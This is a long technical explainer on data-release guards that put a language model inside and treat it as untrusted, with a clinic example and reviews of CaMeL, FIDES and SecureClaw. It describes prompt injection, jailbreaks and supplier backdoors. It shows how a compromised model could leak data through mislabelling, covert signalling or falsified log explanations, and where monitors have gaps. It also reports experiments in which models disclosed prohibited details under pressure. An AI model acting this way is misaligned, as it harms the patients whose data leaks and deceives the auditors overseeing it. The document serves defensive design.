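# Data-release guards that treat their own language model as untrusted

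## What a data-release mediator does, and what the language model does inside it

A data-release mediator receives requests for private data from people or programs and decides whether to send the data unchanged, send a less revealing version, or send nothing. For example, it might sit between a hospital's patient files and an insurer, or between a person's mailbox and a website whose form an automated assistant is filling in.

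Data-release mediators are decades older than language models. Designers now put language models inside them because requests, privacy policies and much of the data are written in ordinary prose, which conventional software handles badly. But people can manipulate a language model through the text it processes, and a mediator has to process text from people who may have no right to the data they want. Some designers therefore treat the mediator's own model as untrusted. They let it read and make proposals, but try to build the rest of the system so that the data stays protected even if an adversary controls everything the model writes.

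### From request to release

The running example is an invented clinic that stores each patient's date of birth and can release it at four levels of detail: the full date (level 3), the birth year (level 2), a ten-year age band (level 1) or nothing at all (level 0). An insurer deals with the clinic regularly, and how much it may learn depends on why it asks. The release ceiling is the most detailed version of a piece of data that the policy permits in a given case.

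| Insurer's purpose | Release ceiling | The most the clinic may send about a patient born on 14 March 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a claim | 2 | 1987 |
| Research | 1 | 30 to 39 |
| Marketing | 0 | Nothing |

No purpose entitles this insurer to the full date. The ceiling is also only an upper limit, and the clinic may always send less.

Suppose the insurer writes that it is settling a claim for a knee operation and needs the patient's date of birth. The mediator first has to intercept the request, which it can do only if the insurer has no other way to get the records, such as a direct database login or a forgotten script that still sends out a weekly export.

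Then it authenticates the requester. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. A password or a digital signature can establish who is asking but not why, and the clinic's ceiling can be anywhere from 0 to 2 depending on the reason. The insurer's marketing staff may well share a login with its claims staff, in which case the login doesn't show which purpose a request serves.

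Once the requester is identified, the mediator makes the policy decision. It finds the right rule using a policy key, which consists of who asks, for which field, for what purpose and to what destination. Here the key is the insurer, the date of birth, payment of a claim and the address of the claims office, and the rule for that key sets a ceiling of 2. The stored value is more detailed than that, so a transformation has to follow. This is easy for a single field, because a fixed function (a projection) can turn 14 March 1987 into 1987. But if the insurer has asked for a doctor's letter, someone or something has to find every phrase in it that reveals the birthday.

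The mediator then sends the result to the destination in the key and logs the request, the decision and the released version. The log doesn't prevent a bad release, but it lets the clinic find out later what was released and under which rule. If the log copies the full date into a file that more people can open, the log itself leaks the date.

### The guards that came before

American defence agencies were building mediators by the late 1970s, because their computers held information that some of their users had no clearance to see. Gerald Dinneen, then an Assistant Secretary of Defense, described a hypothetical but typical case in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative Program* (1979). A message system has twenty-five sources of information and as many as two hundred distribution points. Five of the sources refuse to take part, because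 their material might reach ten distribution points that lack the clearance or the need to know. Dinneen wanted the department to build the application on a computer it could rely on to keep the levels apart, rather than clear everybody to too high a level, run duplicate systems, or deny some people data they needed for their jobs.

Most organisations ended up running a separate network for each classification level, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), an article on multilevel security (the handling of several classification levels together). Someone on a Secret network who held a Confidential file had no safe way to send it to a colleague on a Confidential network, since Secret material might travel with it. Downgrading guards handled such transfers, passing data from a higher network to a lower one after some form of review.

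Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, surveyed several guards that were still under development. ACCAT GUARD joined two databases at different security levels. Human operators monitored requests from the lower database and sanitized the responses before sending them back. FORSCOM GUARD, which the Army was testing, put a single operator between several terminals and a host computer. Its programs included substantial information about what users were likely to be doing on the host, which made the filter more accurate. A group at the University of Texas built a simple "message flow modulator" with the same basic design as the clinic's mediator. It dropped some messages and transformed and forwarded the rest, and the group proved some of its properties mathematically.

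Human review became less careful over time. Cryptosmith reports that military security officers told of reviewers who came to approve everything without reading it, partly to keep messages moving and partly out of boredom. Landwehr describes a similar problem with SIGMA, a military message system that asked users to confirm any action that could cause an insecure flow of information. Most users confirmed every operation without thinking about what it implied. Neither account gives counts, so both are anecdotal, but they describe the same problem in different systems with different kinds of staff. Even an alert reviewer could miss text, because word processors often kept it in the file after its author had tried to remove it.

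Automation helped where the material was regular. The Standard Mail Guard passed an e-mail only if its author had reviewed it, labelled it for release and signed it digitally. It checked the signer against a list of authorised senders and blocked any message that contained words associated with classified information. Other guards reviewed database records field by field under detailed rules and sanitised certain fields before release. Cryptosmith notes that many of these handled force deployment data, which is highly formatted. A doctor's letter is much less regular, so a word list that stops "born on" will still let through a remark that the patient turned 39 in the spring.

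### Four jobs for a language model

Designers began using language models in mediators to fill that gap. A model can have up to four jobs, and a mediator may well use a model for one of them and ordinary software for the rest.

*Classifying the request.* Applying the policy requires turning the requester's message into the facts of the policy key. The insurer might write that it is "reviewing outcomes among older members ahead of next year's product launch", which could mean research or marketing. The clinic would release an age band for research and nothing for marketing. A form with a fixed menu of purposes avoids this ambiguity if the designer has foreseen every purpose and requesters will fill it in. A language model can classify the letter as written. FORSCOM GUARD's programmers had a similar aim when they hand-coded knowledge of users' likely activities into the filter.

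The language model can interpret a written policy by reading its current wording for each request and proposing which clause applies. Software can easily consult a table of ceilings, but a person has to fill it in first. Privacy policies and contracts are prose, with exceptions, cross-references and phrases such as "reasonably necessary", so a lawyer needs time to translate them into a table, and the table goes out of date when the policy or contract is revised.

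*Rewriting the data.* Projections work on fields, but a letter is free text. A reader may be able to infer the patient's age from a sentence about her retirement or the year she left school. Crossing out digits misses these clues, and crossing out whole paragraphs leaves the claims handler with nothing to work from. A language model can rewrite the letter without the clues so that it still reads as a letter and explains the knee operation. Of the model's jobs, this is probably the one where the alternatives to using a model are worst.

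*Checking the result.* Before any text is released, a second reading compares it with what the policy allows. This was the job of the human reviewers who stopped reading the messages. A model can check every message without relying on anyone's patience, and it can check for meaning, unlike the older filters, which looked for words.

*Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one current mediator. Its models extract the user's restrictions, interpret policy, rewrite and check, while ordinary software controls the release.

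### The reference monitor, and where a model falls short of it

The standard for judging such an arrangement comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force. Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders out. The study's panel was worried about malicious users, who have legitimate access to a system and try to get more from it than the rules permit. An insurer with a valid login that tries to get full dates of birth it isn't permitted to see is in that position.

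The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be, in Anderson's words, "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness the builders can assure.

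Anderson used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, to show how demanding this is. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran without that check, even when acting for a user, so the operating system itself had to count as part of the security mechanism. It and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. Trial attacks could reveal flaws but could not replace analysis, because a team that fails to break in still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

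A language model fails at least two of these requirements. It is not small enough to review, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can check the way a programmer reviews code. The text it processes can also change what it does, so anyone allowed to send a request can tamper with it. The remaining requirement, that the system always invokes the check, depends on the software around the model.

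The panel was more hopeful elsewhere in the same study. It thought a secure query system was feasible even on existing machines, provided the mechanism checked every reference to the database and users could do nothing except query. It still worried that somebody might plant a hidden way in while building the software. A mediator is a system of this narrow kind. The panel also acknowledged that a reference monitor depends on certain assumptions, including positive identification of users at all times and protected lines of communication. If the insurer's password leaks, a thief can use it to get whatever the clinic's table of ceilings allows the insurer.

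Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply directly to mediators. The two offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

Complete mediation requires every path by which data could leave to pass through the same check, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It also means that the mediator can't assume a stored decision still holds. If the clinic ends its contract with the insurer on Monday, a permission that the mediator stored on Friday is no longer valid.

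Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless a listed condition permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the clinic forgets to enter a rule that permits a release, the insurer gets a refusal and complains the same day. If the clinic releases data by default and forgets to enter a prohibition, the data goes out and nobody complains, so the error can last for years. A mediator that follows this principle is fail-closed, which means that it withholds the data if there is an error, a timeout or an invalid output.

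Least privilege gives each program only the access that its job requires, and the four jobs require different access. A model that classifies the insurer's message needs the message but not the patient's file. A model that interprets policy doesn't need the file either. A model that rewrites the doctor's letter has to see the letter. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term confinement for this situation, in which a borrowed program works on data but is prevented from releasing it. A language model from an outside supplier is a borrowed program.

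The trusted code, meaning the ordinary software with its policy tables and keys, enforces the guarantee and must work correctly for it to hold. Security engineers also call it the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on the code, whether or not the code deserves trust. At the 1979 seminar, the Department of Defense used the word differently, as praise for systems with safeguards strong enough to process several levels of classified information at once. At the clinic, the trusted code includes the login check, the table of ceilings, the function that turns a date into a year, and the program that finally sends the message. Designers who treat the model as untrusted try to keep it out of the trusted code.

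They do so because a model can be manipulated through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is user input that makes a model disregard its rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, which the model then follows as if they came from its operator. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides injections into direct ones, where the attacker adds instructions to a user's otherwise harmless input, and indirect ones, where the attacker plants them in a web page or document that the system later retrieves. At the clinic, the insurer's letter could contain a jailbreak, and a third party's attachment could contain an injection that the insurer doesn't know about. Either could leave the clinic with a compromised model, meaning one whose output an adversary partly or fully controls, and the trusted code has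 no sure way to tell that output from an uncompromised model's.

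## How the model inside can be turned, and what it could then attempt

Besides the insurer, several other people can influence the clinic's model, because their text reaches it too. Whoever built the model can also influence it, without sending the clinic anything.

### Routes to the model

The most direct way to turn the model is through the requester's message. The insurer writes it, the model has to read it, and if one message fails the insurer can send another. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of adversary, who questions an assistant over many turns and adapts each request to the previous answer.

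The protected data can also carry an adversary's text. A patient's file contains referral letters from other practices and forms the patient filled in, and may well include the insurer's own earlier correspondence. A model that rewrites a doctor's letter reads everything in it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that treats all data as untrusted, including the user's own. Unlike some rival systems, GAAP therefore doesn't need anyone to label each document correctly as trusted or untrusted.

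Policy text is a third way to turn the model. A mediator that checks a recipient's privacy policy is reading a document the recipient wrote, so Yang and colleagues classify the website evidence their mediator retrieves as untrusted. The clinic's contract with the insurer is less risky because lawyers on both sides have read it, though they may not have read a recently added annex.

Other software can influence the model if it shares the model's context, the text the model reads as it writes. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied the apps that outside companies run inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. There were 888 of them by May 2026, up from 122 the previous December. When a user connects several apps, they share one conversation with no barrier between them, so text from one app can change what the model later does with another. All six ChatGPT models in the study followed planted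 instructions. If the clinic ran its mediator in the same conversation as an appointment-booking app, whoever controlled the booking app could influence the mediator without requesting a record.

Finally, a model's supplier could train it to behave well until some condition arises. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) allows for a supplier that trains a model to evade the defences around it, and GAAP likewise assumes no trust in the model or its training. By contrast, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) excludes supply-chain attacks. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker, though an operator can drop that assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment. Screening incoming text does little against a dishonest supplier,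 because the text that triggers the bad behaviour may look ordinary.

### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C, who wrote the warning and is the centre's technical director for platforms research, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly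 as SQL injection.

He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party persuades to misuse its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that the risk in a language model can only be reduced, and that the remaining risk is too high for some systems.

Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing free text with the structured messages that apps exchange on a phone. When one Android app sends a message to another, the core of the operating system checks who is calling, the service the caller wants, the type of transaction and the size of the message. It then forwards the contents without interpreting them, so they can't affect its decision. A model that checks free text has to interpret the text to reach a decision, so the text helps determine that decision.

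If a clinic has an insurer pick the purpose for its request from a menu of three, a few lines of code can reject anything else, and no wording can alter that code. But if the insurer sends a letter, ordinary software can't reliably tell an explanation from an instruction, because the difference depends on meaning.

Better isolation helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues sketch an ideal design in which every app has its own context and a mediator inspects whatever comes back, so no app can write directly into another's context. But the results would still come back as prose, and a model would still have to judge them. They cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues that, for any behaviour a model has a non-zero probability of producing, some prompt can elicit it. The theorem shows only that such a prompt exists, so a defence could still make it very hard to find. But Wang and colleagues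 also cite an experiment in which no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple".

An adversary can also deceive a second model that guards the first, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their review of guardrails against jailbreaks.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Shim and colleagues leave it out of their study partly for this reason, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. But people can keep trying to trick a mediator, and the clinic can't take back a date of birth once it has sent it. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, regard any non-zero rate of successful attacks as unacceptable in regulated settings. Human records clerks don't meet that standard either, but an attacker can send a model ten thousand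 requests overnight, far more than anyone could put to a clerk.

David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than relying on filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. This extends least privilege, and it suits the model that classifies the insurer's letter, which needs no patient files anyway. The rule is much harder to apply to the model that rewrites the doctor's letter, because that model needs the whole letter even if somebody outside the clinic wrote part of it.

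### What a compromised model could attempt

If an adversary controls every word the model writes, the most obvious attack is to release too much, for instance by proposing 14 March 1987 when the ceiling allows only 1987. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a privacy system for automated assistants, lists three ways disclosures typically go wrong, and a compromised model could use any of them on purpose. It could send the protected fact or more detail than the task needs. It could send information to too wide an audience, such as a group thread. Or it could omit the fact but include enough context for the recipient to work it out, such as a remark that the patient turns 40 next March.

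A compromised model could also mislabel the request. If it classifies a marketing letter as a claim, the clinic's software, though working correctly, applies the rule for claims, which raises the ceiling from 0 to 2, and sends the birth year. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that an adversary who can't corrupt the facts about who is sending what to whom may still persuade the model that the request is legitimate. Ma and Schmid (2026) add in *SecureClaw* that a compromised system might also change recipients or reuse approvals.

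Permitted output can also leak secrets. Karthikeyan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. Suppose a query returns Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and Bob's otherwise. Alice may see either figure, but the one she receives reveals whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. At the clinic, a compromised model handling a claim could send the birth year for patients with diabetes and the age band for everyone else. Both are within the ceiling, but an insurer that knew the arrangement could work out which patients have diabetes. A model rewriting a letter would have far more ways to encode information, through its wording and the order of its sentences.

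Some adversaries may want to disrupt the clinic's work rather than obtain data. A compromised model could reject every request, or produce output so garbled that the clinic has to withhold everything. No secrets would leak, but claims would go unpaid, and staff would have a reason to send records some other way. Hempel and colleagues leave attacks on availability out of scope, as do several others.

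The model could also falsify its explanation. If it writes in the log that the insurer needed a birth year to settle a claim, an auditor who relies on that sentence won't find out that the letter was about marketing.

### Honest error and deliberate pressure

Models also leak data when nobody is attacking them. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a personnel department's AI assistant that looks up Aaron's salary when its user asked for Aron's. Most recent work concerns agents like this one, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Millstone and colleagues design their system so that its guarantees hold whether an agent misbehaves because of an attack, a fault or ordinary pursuit of its task. That is sensible for enforcement, since a released date of birth is equally public whatever caused the release.

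The cause of a failure matters more when measuring the risk. Tests on ordinary requests can fairly estimate how often honest errors will happen in ordinary use. They are much less useful for estimating how often an adversary will succeed, because an adversary can look for a request that makes the model fail and then send it repeatedly.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, ran an experiment that bears on both. They gave a model the age, gender, income bracket and occupation of an invented person and asked it to draft neutral background for a product offer. The experiment's rules prohibited the model from putting any of these details in its output. The researchers varied the pressure from an untrusted source to include the details, using six levels that ranged from none to a claimed override by someone in authority. They also varied how explicitly the trusted instructions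 ruled the details out, using four levels. They ran each of the 24 combinations once on each of five model configurations, for a total of 120 sessions.

Half the sessions (60) disclosed at least one prohibited detail. This table shows how many of the six sessions in each cell had a disclosure.

| Model | No visible rule | General rule to minimise data | Ban on the four details | Ban tied to purpose and destination |
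|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All models, out of 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

Stricter instructions reduced disclosure overall. The strictest version reduced it to zero for both DeepSeek models, but Claude-Sonnet-4.6 still disclosed as often as it had with no visible rule. When a model did disclose, it usually disclosed most of the profile, on average 3.25 of the four details.

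The disclosure rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 to 75.0% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6. Haiku's rate is somewhat low because an output that couldn't be parsed counts as a session without a disclosure. Dong and colleagues couldn't parse 11 of the 120 outputs, and ten of those came from Haiku. Haiku disclosed in 5 of its 24 sessions, or 36% of the 14 that could be parsed.

The sessions with no visible rule are closest to honest error, because nobody had told the model what to leave out. In the other 90 sessions the model had a rule and broke it 40 times. At least 25 of those disclosures happened under some pressure, because only 15 of the 90 sessions had none. The paper doesn't give rates by level of pressure, so we can't tell how many of the 25 would have happened anyway. The experiment used a single invented task with one run per combination, and it captured the outputs locally, so no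 data went to an outside recipient.

The DeepSeek models disclosed details in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never contained the wording about exceptions that the researchers searched for. A reviewer looking for an admission in that text would have missed all 26 disclosures, even though nobody had asked the models to conceal anything.

The other result is negative. Dong and colleagues tested whether a prohibited income could influence other parts of the output without appearing there. They gave the two DeepSeek models incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, and found no sign of influence: the product tier was "standard" in all 60 calls. In a control where the rules allowed income to set the tier, both models followed the mapping in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an influence. But the researchers pressured the models to state the details openly, and a model told to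 smuggle them out might well behave differently.

### What recent designs assume

Designers differ over which of these adversaries they plan for. *AirGapAgent* (2024), an early design, treats the outside party as hostile and the user's own task as trusted. It works out which data the task needs before the outside party can influence the choice. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) distinguishes four classes of adversary and directly evaluates an "honest-but-curious" one, who reads whatever passes but doesn't interfere. It also acknowledges that the mediator can become a target because it may hold the table that turns placeholders back into real values.

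*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) focuses on the risk that the remote company running the model can keep and inspect every request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about how the model reasons.

| Work | Whom or what it guards against | Is the model trusted? | What must stay sound |
|---|---|---|---|
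| *AirGapAgent* | A hostile outside party | Yes, to choose the data before that party can influence it | The user's task; the separation between choosing data and talking to the outside party |
| Shim and colleagues | A recipient who manipulates the agent's judgement | Yes; prompt injection is out of scope | The agent, its tools and the check on outgoing data |
| *PrivacyFlow* | Disclosure to people not entitled to a fact | Yes, to describe each disclosure and give the verdict | The agent's own judgement |
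| Yang and colleagues | Untrusted website text and proposed content | Yes, as part of the local service | The local mediation service and its stored state |
| *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* | A remote provider that inspects requests; hostile retrieved text | Not with protected values | Local mediator, recovery store and executor |
| *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* | A hostile agent and hostile inputs of any kind | No, nor its training | The environment that runs the agent and tracks its data |
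| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Hostile agents and outside content | No | Interception of actions, tracking of data origins, the monitor and the policy |
| Millstone and colleagues | An agent that exceeds its job for any reason | No | Platform, proxy, connector, backend and the data owner's policy |
| Hempel and colleagues | Whoever controls content the agent reads | No; it may be fully adversarial | Isolation layer, host and monitor; an outside model provider must not collude |
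| Karthikeyan and colleagues | An adversary who controls the model's output | No | The encryption software around the model; correct tags on the data |
| Ma and Schmid | Prompt injection and a compromised agent | No | Gateway, data store, policy engine and executor |
| Shkolnikov | Hostile text and a hostile supplier | No | Operator, labelling of inputs, monitor and the software that acts |

The first four designs guard against outsiders but rely on a sound model. Shim and colleagues argue forcefully against leaving enforcement to the model. If the model judges a conversation that the adversary controls, they write, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". They therefore put a mandatory check outside the conversation. But they still assume a trustworthy agent, and they concede that prompt injection could make the agent give out data without invoking the defence. A low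 leak rate in such a study is evidence of how a sound model behaves under pressure from a persistent requester, but not of what would happen at a clinic whose model was compromised.

A design can also distrust the model for one guarantee and depend on its behaviour for another. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that, even if the agent is fully adversarial, every action leaving its environment passes their monitor and nobody outside sees the effect of an action the monitor refuses. They don't guarantee that the monitor releases the right actions. That depends on the agent not deliberately disguising where a piece of data came from, and on who or what decides the cases that the written policy leaves open. By default, that is another language model, which reads untrusted text and is itself a target for prompt injection.

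Even the designs that trust the model least must trust the people who write the policy. Millstone and colleagues put malicious policy authors out of scope, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* offers no guarantee if the policy itself permits something unsafe. If a clerk at the clinic enters 2 instead of 0 in the marketing row, the trusted code that enforces the table will send out birth years, even without an adversary.

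## Separating the model's proposal from the release decision

Suppose the clinic has filled in its table of ceilings correctly, but an adversary controls every word the model writes. The clinic can still keep the full date of birth from the insurer if the model only suggests what to send and trusted code makes the decision.

### The release rule

Trusted code looks up the policy key, k, in the table and finds the release ceiling, c(k), a whole number from 0 to 3. The model reads the request and proposes a level, m. Trusted code then computes the level it will release, r:

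- If m is one of the four levels, r = min(c(k), m), the smaller of the two numbers.
- If m is anything else, r = 0.

Finally, trusted code applies the projection for level r to the stored date and sends the result.

Whatever the model writes, r never exceeds c(k). If m is invalid, r is 0, and no ceiling is below 0. If m is valid, r is the smaller of c(k) and m, so it can't exceed c(k). These two cases cover every possible output, including an empty one or ten pages of prose, and neither depends on how the model arrived at m. The result therefore holds even if the model is faulty or its supplier trained it to deceive.

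The validity check has to come before the comparison. Otherwise, if the model wrote −1, the minimum would be −1, which isn't a level, and the projection function might handle it unpredictably.

A stricter design ignores the proposal and sets r = c(k). Because m doesn't appear in the formula, changing the model's output doesn't change what the insurer receives, a property called noninterference. The minimum rule lacks this property unless the ceiling is 0. With a ceiling of 2, for example, the insurer receives the birth year if the proposal is 2 and nothing if it is 0.

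Here is what the clinic sends when a compromised model asks for level 3 every time.

| Insurer's purpose | c(k) | m | Sent under r = min(c(k), m) | Sent under r = c(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a claim | 2 | 3 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Research | 1 | 3 | 30 to 39 | 30 to 39 |
| Marketing | 0 | 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The two rules give the same results here because the model proposed a level above the ceiling. They differ when it proposes a level below the ceiling. Suppose a claims handler needs only an age band, and an uncompromised model therefore proposes level 1. The guard sends "30 to 39" under the minimum rule and "1987" under the stricter one. The minimum rule never releases more detail than the stricter rule and sometimes releases less. However, it lets a compromised model withhold a birth year the claims office is entitled to, and signal other facts through its choice among permitted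 levels.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that k does not depend on the model. If the model mislabels the insurer's purpose, the proof still holds, but for the wrong ceiling.

Second, everything that leaves the clinic must go through the rule, including anything the model writes itself, such as a covering note to the insurer.

Third, code must do the transformation. If the model wrote the reply, it could put 14 March 1987 in a message the software marked as level 2. The levels must also be nested, so that a lower number means less information. An age band computed from the full date breaks this slightly. A patient born in 1986 moves from "30 to 39" to "40 to 49" on her birthday in 2026, so the band can show whether that birthday has passed, which the birth year can't. Computing the band from the birth year alone fixes this.

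Most recent systems are agents that send emails, edit files and make payments, so the model proposes an action instead of a number. Microsoft advises designers of such agents to assume that anything an agent can do for its user could happen through a mistake or an attack. Four systems show how designers have kept the final decision in ordinary software.

### CaMeL

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on a pattern with two language models that Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and requests calls to tools, which are outside functions such as sending an email, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that text and returns values.

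In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program, and an interpreter made of ordinary software runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, the interpreter tags the data that tools return and marks anything from an untrusted source. Security policies allow or block tool calls based on these tags.

At the clinic, a staff member might ask CaMeL to answer the insurer's latest letter. The privileged model would write a program that fetches the letter, has the quarantined model extract the request, fetches the patient's record and sends a reply. The letter could cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong request, but it couldn't add a step to the program. If the program tried to send the full date to the insurer, the interpreter would check the date's tags against the policy and block the reply.

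The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the privileged model needs a description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable number of tasks. A designer writes these descriptions once for each set of tools, which takes modest effort.

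CaMeL doesn't assume that the privileged model is compromised. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) adopts a threat model that it attributes to CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems, in which the user, the planning model and the tools are trusted. These systems protect the planning model by keeping hostile text away from it. That works at the clinic only if the instruction comes from the clinic's staff and the insurer's letter is treated as data. If the letter went to the privileged model as the user's request, the insurer would determine the plan, and only the policies could keep it from getting the records.

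CaMeL also lacks a proof that its tracking catches every flow of information. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps. First, when a program's next step depends on a secret, CaMeL updates the tags only for the branch the program takes. A value that the program leaves unchanged can then reveal the secret while still carrying a public tag. Second, CaMeL doesn't track the loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

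*CaMeLoT* also notes that the policies apply at particular moments in a run, so they cannot naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring every request to eventually get an answer.

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack). It also plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL's released code on it through an adapter, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. The two gaps are real, but AgentDojo's attacks didn't exploit them.

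### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. It labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If the claims office and the patient may read one document, and the patient and her doctor may read another, only the patient may read a summary of both.

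A task proceeds as follows:

1. The model asks for a tool call, such as fetching the insurer's letter.
2. Software compares the label on the result with the label on the conversation so far. If the result's label is stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about them, and limit the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no.
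4. Before each call, software replaces the names with the stored data and checks the labels. Trusted content alone must have led to any consequential action, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.
5. If a check fails, the software blocks the call.

Without variables, the whole conversation would take on the label of everything the model had read, so one untrusted email could block the agent from consequential actions for the rest of the task. The clinic's proposal m works like the limited answers in step 3. Because the model can return only one of four levels, m conveys at most two bits, far too few to encode a date of birth.

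FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, secret data doesn't affect what outsiders can observe. But the sequence may depend on a secret, so someone who can see which calls the agent makes may learn something. Noninterference would require that secrets affect nothing an outsider sees. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because the agent could hardly make a publicly visible call after reading anything confidential. The clinic's minimum rule makes a similar compromise, since it limits each release but lets the model choose below the limit.

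Costa and colleagues trust the model, but their check on readers depends less on that trust than their check on consequential actions does. The check on readers compares the data's label with the list of recipients. A compromised model can choose the recipients, but it can't change the label or skip the check. The check on consequential actions assumes that a model which has read only trusted text will propose sound actions, an assumption that a dishonest model supplier would undermine.

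On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes in the last case, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was genuine. Across all the agents they tested, the cases they discounted included calls that the software had blocked, but also actions that the policies allowed, such as sending Slack messages without links, so the zero means that no attack violated the policies.

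Costa and colleagues also chose their labels with hindsight. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a clinic has no list of the attacks it will face. Microsoft has since released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, so other developers who use it now have to label their own data.

### SecureClaw

SecureClaw assumes less about the model. Ma and Schmid allow the model and the software that runs it, together called the runtime, to be fully adversarial. They rely instead on a gateway, a data store, a policy engine and an executor, none of which uses a language model to enforce security. Their own example is an agent that has to send an invoice to an approver:

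1. The gateway puts the invoice in the data store and gives the runtime an opaque handle, a reference such as INV_42 that the runtime can pass around but can't open. It adds a short summary with the vendor, the amount and the due date.
2. The runtime proposes sending INV_42 to the approver.
3. The gateway adds the authenticated caller and session, writes out the complete request in a fixed format and computes a keyed digest, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. The policy engine approves or refuses that exact request.
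4. The executor, the only component that can call the email service, recomputes the digest. It also checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused. Only then does it fetch the invoice and send it.

If the runtime changes the recipient after step 3, the digest no longer matches and the executor rejects the request. Ma and Schmid call this request-bound authorization. They prove that a hostile runtime can get an unapproved request through only by forging an approval or finding two different requests with the same digest. Its chance of success is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two attacks, and standard cryptography makes both negligible. The proof assumes, among other things, that the executor controls every route to the outside and that the written request includes everything that affects the action.

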